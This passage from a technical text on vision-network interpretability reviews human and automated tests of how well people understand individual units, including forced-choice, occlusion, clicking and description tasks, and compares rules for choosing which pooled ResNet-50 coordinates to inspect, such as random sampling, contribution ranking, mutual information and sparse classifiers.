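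They suspect that the cause is the difference in content between the sets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. The scoring rule could increase the effect of such differences, because the threshold $T_k$ also comes from the probe images. If a unit responds strongly to pool tables and weakly to horses, a set with many pool tables may push the threshold above the unit's response to horses. The threshold is lower in a set without pool tables, so the unit can be labelled "horse".

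Manual descriptions have the same weakness. The five photographs for each pair in Salient ImageNet all come from one predicted class, so a coordinate may look like "flower" in photographs of butterflies and "petals" in photographs of daisies. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data. For the robust ResNet-50, that means ImageNet, preferably searched both across all classes and within the class of interest. If coordinate 1456 also responds strongly to belts, watch straps or dog collars, a search limited to purses will miss it.

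## Testing an interpretation with people

If "buckle" is a good description of coordinate 1456, someone who has studied the photographs that activate it most should be able to predict which of two new photographs will activate it more. Barlow's crowd workers described coordinates but made no predictions. In other experiments, people do make predictions, so their accuracy can be measured and compared with chance.

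### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test for channels of Inception V1, with each channel's activation averaged over positions. The participant sees two sets of nine *reference images*, one on each side of the screen. One set activates the channel strongly and the other weakly. Between them are two new photographs, the *query images*, taken from opposite ends of the channel's activation range over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The participant chooses the query image that they think activates the channel strongly, and would be right 50 per cent of the time by guessing.

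The query images are always photographs, but the reference images can be photographs or pictures synthesised with the method of *Feature Visualization*. In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs as references, 82 per cent with synthetic pictures, and close to 50 per cent with no references. They were also more confident with photographs, and they gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner on average.

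A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied what the participants saw.

| Reference images | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91% | 72% |

Experts did no better than lay participants. In the first experiment, participants scored only slightly higher on channels the researchers had picked as easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant. Published pictures may therefore be more representative than critics had feared.

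Borowski and colleagues defend using photographs as query images because they want to explain how units behave on natural images, although this might seem to give photographs an unfair advantage as references. Their reason is sound, but participants could have matched photographs by general appearance without working out what the channel detects. The researchers were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly.

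The scores are also close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could. The weakly activating references may be less useful for the pooled coordinates of ResNet-50 than they were here, because those coordinates cannot be negative, while the Inception V1 values were taken before the ReLU and could be strongly negative.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

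Supporters of synthesised pictures claim that the pictures isolate what causes a unit to respond. If so, the pictures should help people predict how the unit's response changes when part of a photograph is hidden. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this on 18 channels of Inception V1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

Each trial used two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the channel. Each copy had a flat square, 90 pixels on a side, covering part of the image. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other it was where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. Five groups of 50 crowd workers did the task, and each group had a different kind of reference image.

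| Reference images or rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No references | 60% |
| Synthetic pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, photographs mixed with synthetic pictures, or photographs blurred outside one important patch | 66–67% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the less varied region | 63% |

The group without references did significantly worse than the others, but no kind of reference was significantly better than another. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

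People can evidently reach 60 per cent accuracy by assuming that the network responds more to objects than to blue sky. References raise accuracy about 7 points above that, which is only about 4 points above what a simple rule achieves. The synthetic pictures had no special advantage, even though the task was chosen to suit them. However, a square of fixed size may hide only part of the cause or hide several things at once. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation.

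### Nine networks and harder queries

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the two-photograph test again to compare networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They tested 767 randomly chosen units, about 84 in each of nine networks, and thirty crowd workers judged each unit. The networks included GoogLeNet, two vision transformers, and three versions of ResNet-50: an ordinary one, a robust one, and one trained on images with text using CLIP's method.

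With photographs as references, every network scored around 80 per cent, and most differences between networks were not significant. Larger networks and larger training sets did not improve scores overall. The newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, scored lower than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

Synthetic references gave significantly higher scores for the robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one. This measured effect on people's predictions supports Engstrom and colleagues' visual comparison. Photographs were still far more helpful, even for the robust network. The procedure ensured that the synthetic pictures activated each unit at least as strongly as the best photographs did, so weak activation does not explain the difference. The result is only indirect evidence about plain gradient ascent on a pooled coordinate, because the units came from many layers and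 the pictures came from an adapted version of the method in *Feature Visualization*.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for the ordinary and CLIP-trained ResNet-50s. They kept the same references but took the query images from less extreme parts of the unit's range, at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 photographs do. With synthetic references, it fell close to chance. Units that were easy in the original task did not necessarily stay easy.

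The easy version of the task tests people on extreme images, but Oikarinen and Weng traced most of a channel's effect to less extreme ones. This seriously limits what a score of 80 or 90 per cent means.

The harder queries may have been unfair because the unit responds to something different at lower activations. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This makes the objection less likely but doesn't rule it out, because what a unit responds to can change without a gap in its activations. For example, the ResNet-50 unit responds to snow at its highest activations and to dogs at lower ones.

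### A similarity measure in place of participants

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a network trained to estimate how similar two images look to people.

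Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating references and $E^-$ the weakly activating ones, and let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a query image $q$ and the images in $E$. For each query, the method calculates how much more it resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-).$$

With $q^+$ for the query that really activates the unit strongly and $q^-$ for the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

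$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability rises. Suppose $q^+$ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.4 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has 0.45 and 0.5. The two differences are 0.2 and −0.05, so $p$ is above one half. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of queries.

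The scores correlated with the human results at 0.98 for the averages of whole networks and 0.80 for individual units. Even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82 for individual units, because each human score is an estimate from about 30 answers. The researchers also tested the method on units that nobody had yet judged. They selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then recruited 236 new participants. People did better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and worse on the low-scoring ones.

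Because the group did not need participants, it could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower average scores. The companion site, Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that units in convolutional and linear layers mostly score higher than those in normalisation layers.

DreamSim only compares images and has no description of the unit, yet it predicts people's scores on the original test almost as well as the noise allows. Matching images by appearance therefore seems to be enough to do well. Participants may understand more about the unit than this, but a high score is weak evidence that they do.

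### Answering by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, identified another way to answer correctly without understanding the unit. In their example, the weakly activating references show that the unit is not a corn detector. If one query image shows corn, a participant can correctly choose the other without being able to say what the unit detects.

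To measure the effect, they repeated the task for two of the networks from 2023, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's ranking (position 25,000 out of 50,000), which should reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. If the task measured only understanding of the unit, participants should have scored about 50 per cent. They scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 over 2,480 trials (95 per cent confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0) and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32 over 1,840 trials (51.3 to 55.9).

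The last two rows of the table follow by arithmetic from the first two.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above that baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Share of the possible improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ResNet-50 led the transformer by 3 points, but its baseline is 6.4 points higher. Subtracting each network's baseline puts the transformer ahead by 3.4 points, and Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses.

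The reversal holds only if subtracting the baseline is the right correction. A network with a baseline of 60 per cent can gain only 40 points, compared with 46.4 for the transformer. As a share of the possible gain, the two networks are practically tied. Subtraction may also remove too much, because participants with informative references may rely less on elimination than those without them. It is safer to conclude that a difference of a few points between raw scores is not enough to rank two networks. Most of the differences found in 2023 are that small, and Colin and colleagues ran the control on only two of the nine networks.

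Borowski and colleagues had also tested people without useful references, but they removed both the weakly and the strongly activating images, so participants could not answer by elimination. The criticism weakens their finding that photographs work better than synthetic images less than it weakens the ranking of networks, because photographs also worked better when participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, which ruled out this shortcut.

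### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues propose two replacement tasks with no second image to rule out. In both, the participant first sees a MACO visualisation of the unit, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and a heatmap for each photograph. RISE makes the heatmaps by hiding random parts of each photograph and recording how the activation changes.

In the first task, the participant clicks on the place in a new photograph where they expect the unit to respond. The score depends on the heatmap's value at that place. Let $p$ be the proportion of pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the proportion with values below the heatmap's mean. The score is

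$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest pixel scores 1. This adjustment accounts for the fact that some heatmaps have one small hot spot and others are warm nearly everywhere. A click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75 if 80 per cent of pixels lie below the mean, but 0.9 if only half do.

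The adjustment doesn't give every heatmap the same chance level, though. The average score for random clicks is $0.75 - p_\mu/2$, which is 0.5 in the second case but 0.35 in the first. The adjustment also can't correct for people who click on the most prominent object.

In the second task, the participant describes the unit in a short phrase and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP measures how well the phrase fits small crops around the points of highest activation in the nine photographs. A phrase paired with images for a different unit scores 0.19 on average. A separate language network measures how closely people's descriptions of the same unit agree.

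Colin and colleagues applied both tasks to six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled images, and four were foundation models, general-purpose networks that other systems build on. The units were directions in the last layer, found by a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a small number of directions. After quality checks, 377 participants and about 13,400 responses remained. The table gives the median clicking and description scores and the average confidence.

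| Network | Learned from | Clicking | Fit of description | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 0.803 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 0.860 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 0.710 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 0.796 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 0.797 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
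| SigLIP | Images with text | 0.714 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower on clicking, fit and agreement than ViT-B, a network of the same size trained on labelled images. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for clicking and agreement, so their confidence is a poor substitute for a test.

The main result stayed the same when Colin and colleagues changed the scoring. With heatmaps from another method, ViT-B still ranked first for clicking, but ViT-S dropped from second to fourth. When each of six other networks replaced CLIP for scoring the descriptions, ViT-B again scored higher than the four foundation models.

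The explanations for the gap are less certain, because they rest on six networks. Scores were higher in networks whose heatmaps were more concentrated, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for clicking. The scoring rule can't have produced this correlation, since it gives random clicks lower scores on concentrated heatmaps. Colin and colleagues also report that interpretability is unrelated to performance on classification and other tasks. But clicking scores had a correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, which is not statistically significant with six networks and is compatible with the negative relation that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 networks using a different measure.

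### What carries over to convolutional networks

The problem of elimination applies directly, since ResNet-50 was one of the two networks in the control and had the higher baseline. Anyone who uses the forced-choice task on pooled coordinates should run the same control on the network they are studying. A robust ResNet-50 needs its own baseline, because it may not share the ordinary network's 60 per cent.

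Both new tasks would also work for a pooled coordinate. Its feature map could be the target for clicks, although RISE might give a finer map.

The ranking of the six transformers doesn't apply here, because none of them was convolutional or adversarially trained, and the units were learned directions, which the same group compares with single neurons in separate work. The link with concentrated heatmaps is a reasonable hypothesis for ResNet-50, but there is some evidence against it. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relation between how concentrated an individual unit's activation map was and how well people did on that unit. Both results could be right, since the two studies used different tasks and one compared whole networks while the other compared units.

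### Looking alike, predicting and mattering

Some evaluations show only that a unit's images look alike. In a blind test by Zhou and colleagues, four people and two AI models saw sets of four generated images, described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was. The "clarity" measure in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) similarly reflects how easy it is to see the common theme in a set of examples. Four clear pictures of dogs would get high ratings even if the unit responded just as strongly to cars. Colin and colleagues' description task has the same limitation, because it compares each phrase only with the unit's top images.

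Showing that a person can predict a unit's responses requires testing them on new images. The forced-choice task does this for extreme activations, and its harder versions suggest that accuracy drops quickly as activations become less extreme. The occlusion task goes further by testing whether people can predict how changing a photograph would affect the response. The clicking task tests whether people can locate where in a photograph the unit responds, but not whether they can tell which photographs it responds to more, so someone could click accurately on the fur of every animal without knowing that the unit responds more strongly to otters.

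None of these tasks tests whether the unit matters to the network's output. Colin and colleagues' units probably do matter, because they chose directions that contributed strongly to the network's predictions, but the participants' answers don't show this. Zimmermann and colleagues chose units at random. Borowski and colleagues, citing earlier work by Morcos and colleagues, mention that readable units could even be the less important ones.

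People might perfectly predict the value of a coordinate in the pooled layer that has the same weight for every class and so doesn't affect the class probabilities. There might also be a coordinate whose weights strongly favour "purse" over "backpack", even though nobody can make sense of its top photographs.

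## Choosing which coordinates to inspect

ResNet-50 has about two million coordinate–class pairs. In the extension of Salient ImageNet to all 1,000 classes, a large project for this field, workers judged 5,000 of them, or about one in 400. Every study of these coordinates leaves most of them out, and its conclusions depend on how the researchers chose which ones to inspect.

In the table, $w_{ck}$ is the weight of coordinate $k$ in the score of class $c$, and $\bar R_k$ is the coordinate's mean over some set of images. $E$ is 1 for an image that the network misclassifies and 0 otherwise.

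| Selection rule | Quantity that decides | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | None: every coordinate has the same chance | What is the layer like in general? |
| Hand-picking | How clear the picture looks to the researcher | What do the clearest coordinates look like? |
| Mean activation | $\bar R_k$ | Which patterns are strongest in these images? |
| Classifier weight | $w_{ck}$ | Which coordinate raises class $c$ most per unit of activation? |
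| Mean contribution | $w_{ck}\,\bar R_k$ | Which coordinate adds most to the score of $c$ on average? |
| Gradient times activation | $R_k(x)\,\partial S_c/\partial R_k$ | Which coordinate adds most to the score of $c$ for image $x$? |
| Mutual information with errors | $I(R_k; E)$ | Which coordinate best predicts the network's mistakes? |
| Sparse classifier | Whether a retrained weight differs from zero | Which few coordinates are enough to recognise $c$? |

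### Random samples and hand-picked examples

A random sample is the only one of these selections that supports a claim about the whole layer. Suppose a researcher draws $n$ coordinates at random and a share $p$ of them produce recognisable pictures. The standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 80 coordinates and a share of 50 per cent, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 39 to 61 per cent. For a comparison between two networks with 80 coordinates each, the standard error of the difference is 7.9 points, and a gap of less than about 15 points could easily be due to chance. Finding no coordinates of a given kind is also weak evidence that the layer has none. For example, if none of the 80 responds to text, up to 3.7 per cent of the layer, or about 75 coordinates, might still do so.

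Averages of graded scores are less noisy than yes-or-no shares. Colin and colleagues ran a pilot in which people judged 80 neurons of DINOv2, and the neurons' average score was 0.5555. They then repeatedly drew smaller samples from the same data to measure how much the average varied. Its standard deviation was 0.029 with 10 neurons, 0.014 with 30, and 0.006 with 60. When they kept all 80 neurons but used only one trial for each, it was 0.038. They concluded that, with a fixed budget, it is better to test more units than to collect more answers per unit, and they designed their main study accordingly.

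The figure for 60 neurons understates the uncertainty for the whole network. Those 60 come from the same 80 that supply the reference score, so the two averages will be close. The reported spreads are consistent with sampling without replacement from neurons whose scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.013 when 60 neurons are used to estimate the average for the whole network. The advice still holds, because repeated judgments of the same neurons provide no information about the others.

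Engstrom and colleagues show both random and hand-picked coordinates of the robust network trained on restricted ImageNet. Two neighbouring figures in their appendix have nearly identical captions, but one describes "randomly chosen" components and the other "select" ones. Neither the "select" caption nor the accompanying text gives a rule for the selection. When they demonstrate adding features to photographs, they also use one chosen coordinate and one random one.

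The "select" figure shows how the coordinates in it behave, but it can't be used to estimate how common such coordinates are. Even if only 10 per cent of the layer's coordinates were readable, there would be about 205 good examples to choose from. The random figures are better evidence, but they cover few coordinates, and the comparison with test photographs covers only two. If only 22 per cent of all coordinates were readable, two chosen at random would both be readable about one time in 20.

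For VGG16, Engstrom and colleagues show the first four coordinates of the layer. This is nearly as good as picking them at random, since the units start with random weights and nothing in ordinary training makes their order meaningful. It also prevents the researcher from choosing which ones to show.

Hand-picking doesn't always distort the result much. In the two-photograph test described earlier, Borowski and colleagues found only a slight advantage for channels they had picked as easy to interpret. But they could measure this advantage only because they had also tested randomly chosen channels.

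The same problem arises when researchers choose classes. Singla and Feizi got their 232 classes by combining the 50 with the highest accuracy and the 50 with the lowest, across several networks. They found that 160 of 1,160 pairs (13.8 per cent) were spurious, but because of how they chose the classes, this was not an estimate for ImageNet as a whole. The later study of all 1,000 classes found 12.6 per cent, so in this case the choice of classes made little difference.

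### Activation, weight and contribution

Someone who wants to explain one class needs a ranking instead of a sample. Take three coordinates and suppose that they have these values for some class:

| Coordinate | Mean activation | Weight for the class | Mean contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **2.0** | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | **0.30** |
| C | 0.1 | **1.5** | 0.15 |

Ranking by activation puts A first, ranking by weight puts C first, and ranking by contribution puts B first. All three rankings are valid because they measure different things. A is the strongest pattern in the photographs, but the classifier hardly uses it for this class. C is rarely present, but would raise the score most if it were.

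Another weakness of activations and weights is that their scale is arbitrary. If someone multiplied coordinate C by 20 and divided all its weights by 20, the network would give exactly the same scores. C's mean activation would rise to 2.0, equal to A's, and its weight would fall to 0.075, the lowest of the three, but its contribution would still be 0.15. Training usually penalises large weights, which limits the scales somewhat, but an activation of 1 may still represent different amounts of evidence in two different coordinates.

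Singla and Feizi rank coordinates by contribution. They take all the training images that the robust network assigns to class $c$, average the pooled vectors and multiply each mean by the corresponding weight:

$$IV_{c,k} = w_{ck}\,\bar R_k(c).$$

The five highest-ranked coordinates for each class are the ones that workers labelled core or spurious.

The ranking of coordinates can depend on which images the researcher averages over. The robust network misses nearly three-quarters of the purses, so an average over the images it classifies as "purse" leaves those out and includes other objects it misclassified as purses. That average is suitable for explaining when the network predicts "purse", but not for describing purses. Suppose that in the example above, the mean activation of C rises from 0.1 to 0.3 when the researcher averages over all images that truly belong to the class. C's contribution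 then rises to 0.45, ahead of B's.

A coordinate's contribution also depends on an arbitrary constant in its class weights. Adding 0.2 to A's weight for every class would leave all the probabilities unchanged, but A's contribution would rise from 0.20 to 0.60 and A would rank first. Subtracting each coordinate's average weight over all classes before ranking removes this ambiguity. To explain why the network chose class $c$ over another class $d$, a better ranking uses $(w_{ck}-w_{dk})\,\bar R_k$.

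Evidence against a class is also easy to miss. For example, a coordinate that responds to fins might have a large negative weight for a breed of dog. Photographs of the breed almost never contain fins, so the coordinate's mean contribution across them is close to zero. But it may still keep photographs of fish out of the class. Looking at the most negative weights, or at the contributions in images of a rival class, would reveal it.

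### One image at a time

Averages can also hide a coordinate that strongly affects the score in only a few images. C has a mean activation of 0.1, but that could come from a value of 1.0 in a tenth of the photographs and 0 in the rest. In those photographs, C adds 1.5 to the score, far more than the average contributions of A and B.

Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a separate ranking for each image. The derivative of the class score with respect to a pooled coordinate is $w_{ck}$, so the product is $w_{ck}R_k(x)$, the exact amount that the coordinate adds to the score. Averaging this product over a set of images gives the mean contribution again. In earlier layers, the product only approximates the coordinate's contribution.

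Colin and colleagues used this rule to choose the units for their 2026 comparison of vision transformers. They took one random image from each of the 559 broader categories that group ImageNet's 1,000 labels. For each image, they selected the three learned directions that contributed most to each network's prediction. This gave 1,677 selections per network, but the same direction often came up for several images, so the selections included 545 different directions for CLIP and 1,305 for ViT-B.

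Using the same images for all the networks makes the comparison fairer. The result applies only to directions that matter for predictions, not to everything the layer contains. A direction that affects many images is also more likely to be selected than one that affects few. Colin and colleagues excluded directions that were active on more than 10 per cent of image patches, which removed between about 7 and 90 candidates per network. These directions might be among the hardest to interpret, so excluding them could make a network look easier to interpret than it is.

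### Coordinates that predict errors

Contribution explains the scores that a network gives, whether or not they are right. To find out where a network fails, Singla and colleagues rank the coordinates in Barlow by their *mutual information* with the errors. This measures how much uncertainty about $E$ disappears once the value of the coordinate is known:

$$I(R_k;E) = H(E) - H(E \mid R_k).$$

If a share $e$ of the images are errors, the uncertainty is $H(E) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ bits. It is 1 bit when half the images are errors and 0 bits when all or none are.

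The error rates given earlier are enough to work this out for Barlow's splits. For "purse", the initial uncertainty is 0.891 bits. Splitting the images on the buckle coordinate leaves an average of 0.855 bits, which removes 0.037 bits, or about 4 per cent of the total. For "baseball", splitting on the stitching coordinate removes about 0.16 of the initial 0.49 bits, or roughly a third. The stitching coordinate therefore predicts errors on baseballs much better than the buckle coordinate predicts errors on purses.

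Barlow keeps the 20 coordinates with the highest mutual information and fits a decision tree to them, at most three splits deep. Singla and colleagues chose mutual information because the tree uses the same measure to choose its splits. They rank the tree's groups by multiplying each group's error rate by its share of all errors, so a tiny group with a very high error rate doesn't automatically come first.

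The ranking also depends on how the analyst groups the images. Grouping them by label shows, for example, which purses the network misses, while grouping them by the network's prediction shows what it mistakes for a purse. Barlow groups images both ways, and the selected coordinates can differ between the two.

With 2,048 coordinates to search, some will appear to predict errors by chance. If the coordinates were independent of each other and unrelated to the errors, and the analyst split the images once on each, a rough calculation gives about 0.007 bits for the best coordinate on 1,300 images. Trying many thresholds would raise this figure somewhat, but the purse split is probably well above it. With the 50 validation images available per class, the same calculation gives about 0.18 bits, more than either the purse or the baseball split achieves, which is another reason to use the training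 images.

Singla and Feizi point out a more fundamental limitation, which is that a network can classify images correctly for the wrong reason. If it recognises every photograph of a snorkel by the water around it, it makes no errors, so $H(E)$ is zero and every coordinate has zero mutual information. The network would still fail on a snorkel lying on a table, but the data contain no such photograph. If the network makes a few errors for other reasons, the water coordinate may still look uninformative. Singla and Feizi therefore switched to ranking by contribution, which can reveal the problem because water adds a lot to the score. However, a coordinate with a large contribution may never cause an error.

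### Retraining the classifier with few coordinates

The rankings so far leave open how far down the list to read. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, show that a short list of the largest weights leaves out much of what an ordinary classifier does. They measured ImageNet accuracy with only the ten largest weights for each class, then with only the remaining weights.

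| Network and classifier | All weights | Ten largest per class | All the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, original classifier | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, sparse classifier | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Robust ResNet-50, original classifier | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| Robust ResNet-50, sparse classifier | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |

With the original classifier, the ordinary network keeps most of its accuracy when only the ten largest weights are used, and also when only the other 2,038 are used. The robust network keeps less than half of its accuracy with only the ten largest weights, and does better with only the others. Its evidence for each class is spread over more coordinates, which is a drawback for anyone who chooses a robust network for its readable pictures.

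The sparse classifiers in the table are Wong and colleagues' solution. They leave the network unchanged up to the pooled layer, rescale every coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1, and fit a new linear classifier with a penalty on its weights $\beta$. For a simple regression with target $y$, the problem is

$$\min_{\beta}\;\frac{1}{2N}\,\big\|X^{T}\beta + \beta_0 - y\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\beta\|_1\Big],$$

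where $X$ holds the pooled vectors of $N$ images. For classification, a loss on the class probabilities replaces the squared error. This combination of two penalties is known as the *elastic net*. The second penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, is what produces exact zeros. After each ordinary update, it moves every weight a fixed amount towards zero and stops at zero. If the amount is 0.05, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.25 and a weight of 0.03 disappears.

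The solver starts with $\lambda$ so large that every weight is zero, then lowers it in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value. More coordinates get nonzero weights as the penalty weakens. This produces a series of classifiers, from which Wong and colleagues choose the sparsest one whose validation accuracy is within 5 per cent of the best. About 20 coordinates per class can be enough for an accurate ImageNet classifier. Computing the whole series takes about six hours on one graphics processor.

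They tested whether people could use the shorter lists by showing crowd workers pictures of five coordinates that a robust ResNet-50 used for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and asking which of three photographs the network would consider most likely to belong to that class. Workers were right 63.0 per cent of the time with the sparse classifier and 35.6 per cent with the original one, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. The advantage remained when the correct photograph belonged to another class (57.3 against 30.6 per cent), so workers were not simply recognising the object.

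This sparse classifier used 39 coordinates per class on average, so the five shown made up a substantial part of it, whereas five are a much smaller part of a classifier that uses all 2,048. The result therefore shows that a few pictures can explain more of a sparse classifier, but not that the coordinates it selects are clearer. Another experiment, on an ordinary ResNet-50, gives some evidence that they are clearer. Workers looked at photographs from two classes that shared a coordinate, and they found a common pattern in 20 per cent more cases when the sparse classifier had selected that coordinate.

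Singla and Feizi object that those photographs had no highlighted regions, so workers may have named something the photographs shared that didn't activate the coordinate. They also say that the method cannot analyse the failures of ordinary networks. That seems too strong, since Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse classifier to an ordinary ResNet-50, though the coordinates of such a network are harder to visualise.

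A more serious limitation is that the sparse classifier is a new classifier, with different weights on the same coordinates. It can drop a coordinate that the original network depends on, so a coordinate's absence from the sparse list does not show that the original network does not use it. This is especially likely with near-duplicates. Suppose two coordinates both respond to buckles and always have the same value. A weight of 0.6 on one has the same effect as 0.3 on each, and the absolute-value penalty is 0.6 either way, so that penalty does not favour keeping both. The squared penalty does favour sharing, since $0.6^2 = 0.36$ but $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$, but it has little influence at $\alpha = 0.99$, the value in Wong and colleagues' timing tests.

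Wong and colleagues suggest that the order in which coordinates enter as the penalty weakens could also serve as a ranking for the original network. They thought coordinates that enter early matched the class better, but they based this on sample pictures.

The sparse classifier can also be used to study errors, because setting a single coordinate to zero corrects more than 30 per cent of its mistakes on ImageNet. Workers shown a picture of the wrong class's top coordinate said that it matched the misclassified photograph in 70.7 per cent of cases, compared with 16.6 per cent for a random coordinate. This ablation identifies a coordinate that changes the prediction, whereas mutual information identifies only one that accompanies errors. The results apply to the sparse classifier, and attributing the original classifier's errors to the same coordinate would require repeating the ablation with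 the original weights.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

Random sampling is the way to choose coordinates for describing a layer. The researcher fixes the number of coordinates in advance and publishes every result, including the unreadable ones. Eighty coordinates are enough to distinguish a mostly readable layer from a mostly unreadable one, but not to rank two similar networks. Hand-picked pictures can illustrate the result if the researcher labels them as hand-picked.

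A random sample of coordinates is a poor way to explain a class. If 20 coordinates out of 2,048 account for most of the class's score, a sample of 80 contains none of them about 45 per cent of the time. Ranking coordinates by mean contribution is the best starting point for explaining the network as it stands. The contribution is preferably measured against a rival class and reported with the share of the score difference that the chosen coordinates account for. Gradient times activation suits a single decision. A sparse classifier is a better choice when the researcher can deploy it in place of the original, because its short list of coordinates then describes the classifier in use.

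When there are many errors to study, ranking coordinates by mutual information is the natural first step for finding failures. A second list, ranked by contribution, is needed to catch cues such as the water around the snorkel, which will cause errors only when the images change.

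## Single coordinates or other directions

Ranking the 2,048 pooled coordinates makes sense only if coordinates are better things to inspect than the many other directions in the same space.

### Any basis gives the same class scores

In matrix form, the class scores are $S(x) = W R(x) + b$. Let $M$ be any invertible matrix with 2,048 rows and columns. Then

$$W R(x) + b = (W M^{-1})\,(M R(x)) + b.$$

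The vector $M R(x)$ describes the image with 2,048 new numbers, each a weighted combination of the old ones. Applying the adjusted weights $W M^{-1}$ to these numbers gives exactly the same scores. Suppose a layer has only two coordinates, with values 3 and 1, and a class has weights 2 and −1. The class's score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. If the coordinates are replaced by their sum (4) and difference (2), weights of 0.5 and 1.5 give the same score, since 0.5 × 4 + 1.5 × 2 = 5.

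*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language models. The argument also holds for ResNet-50's pooled activations, because the network applies only a linear classifier to them. The readout therefore gives no reason to prefer single coordinates. Nor does the usual penalty on squared weights, because a rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged. Wong and colleagues' sparse classifiers do favour the axes, because their absolute-value penalty is 0.6 for the weights (0.6, 0) but 0.85 after a 45-degree rotation turns them into (0.42, 0.42). However, that preference comes from the analyst's choice of penalty and isn't evidence of how the network arranged its patterns.

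### Why ReLU might favour the coordinates

The layers before pooling are different because ReLU acts on each channel separately. It turns the input (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the same input is written as a sum and a difference, (0, 2), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and converting back gives (1, −1). A change of basis before a ReLU therefore changes what the network computes, and adjusting the later weights can't in general undo it. Batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each convolution, also works channel by channel.

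Elhage and colleagues call a basis *privileged* when something in the architecture makes its axes special, and they count the channels of convolutional networks as an example. A privileged basis makes patterns more likely to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee it. In ResNet-50, the last ReLU comes just before average pooling, so any alignment it encourages carries over to the pooled layer.

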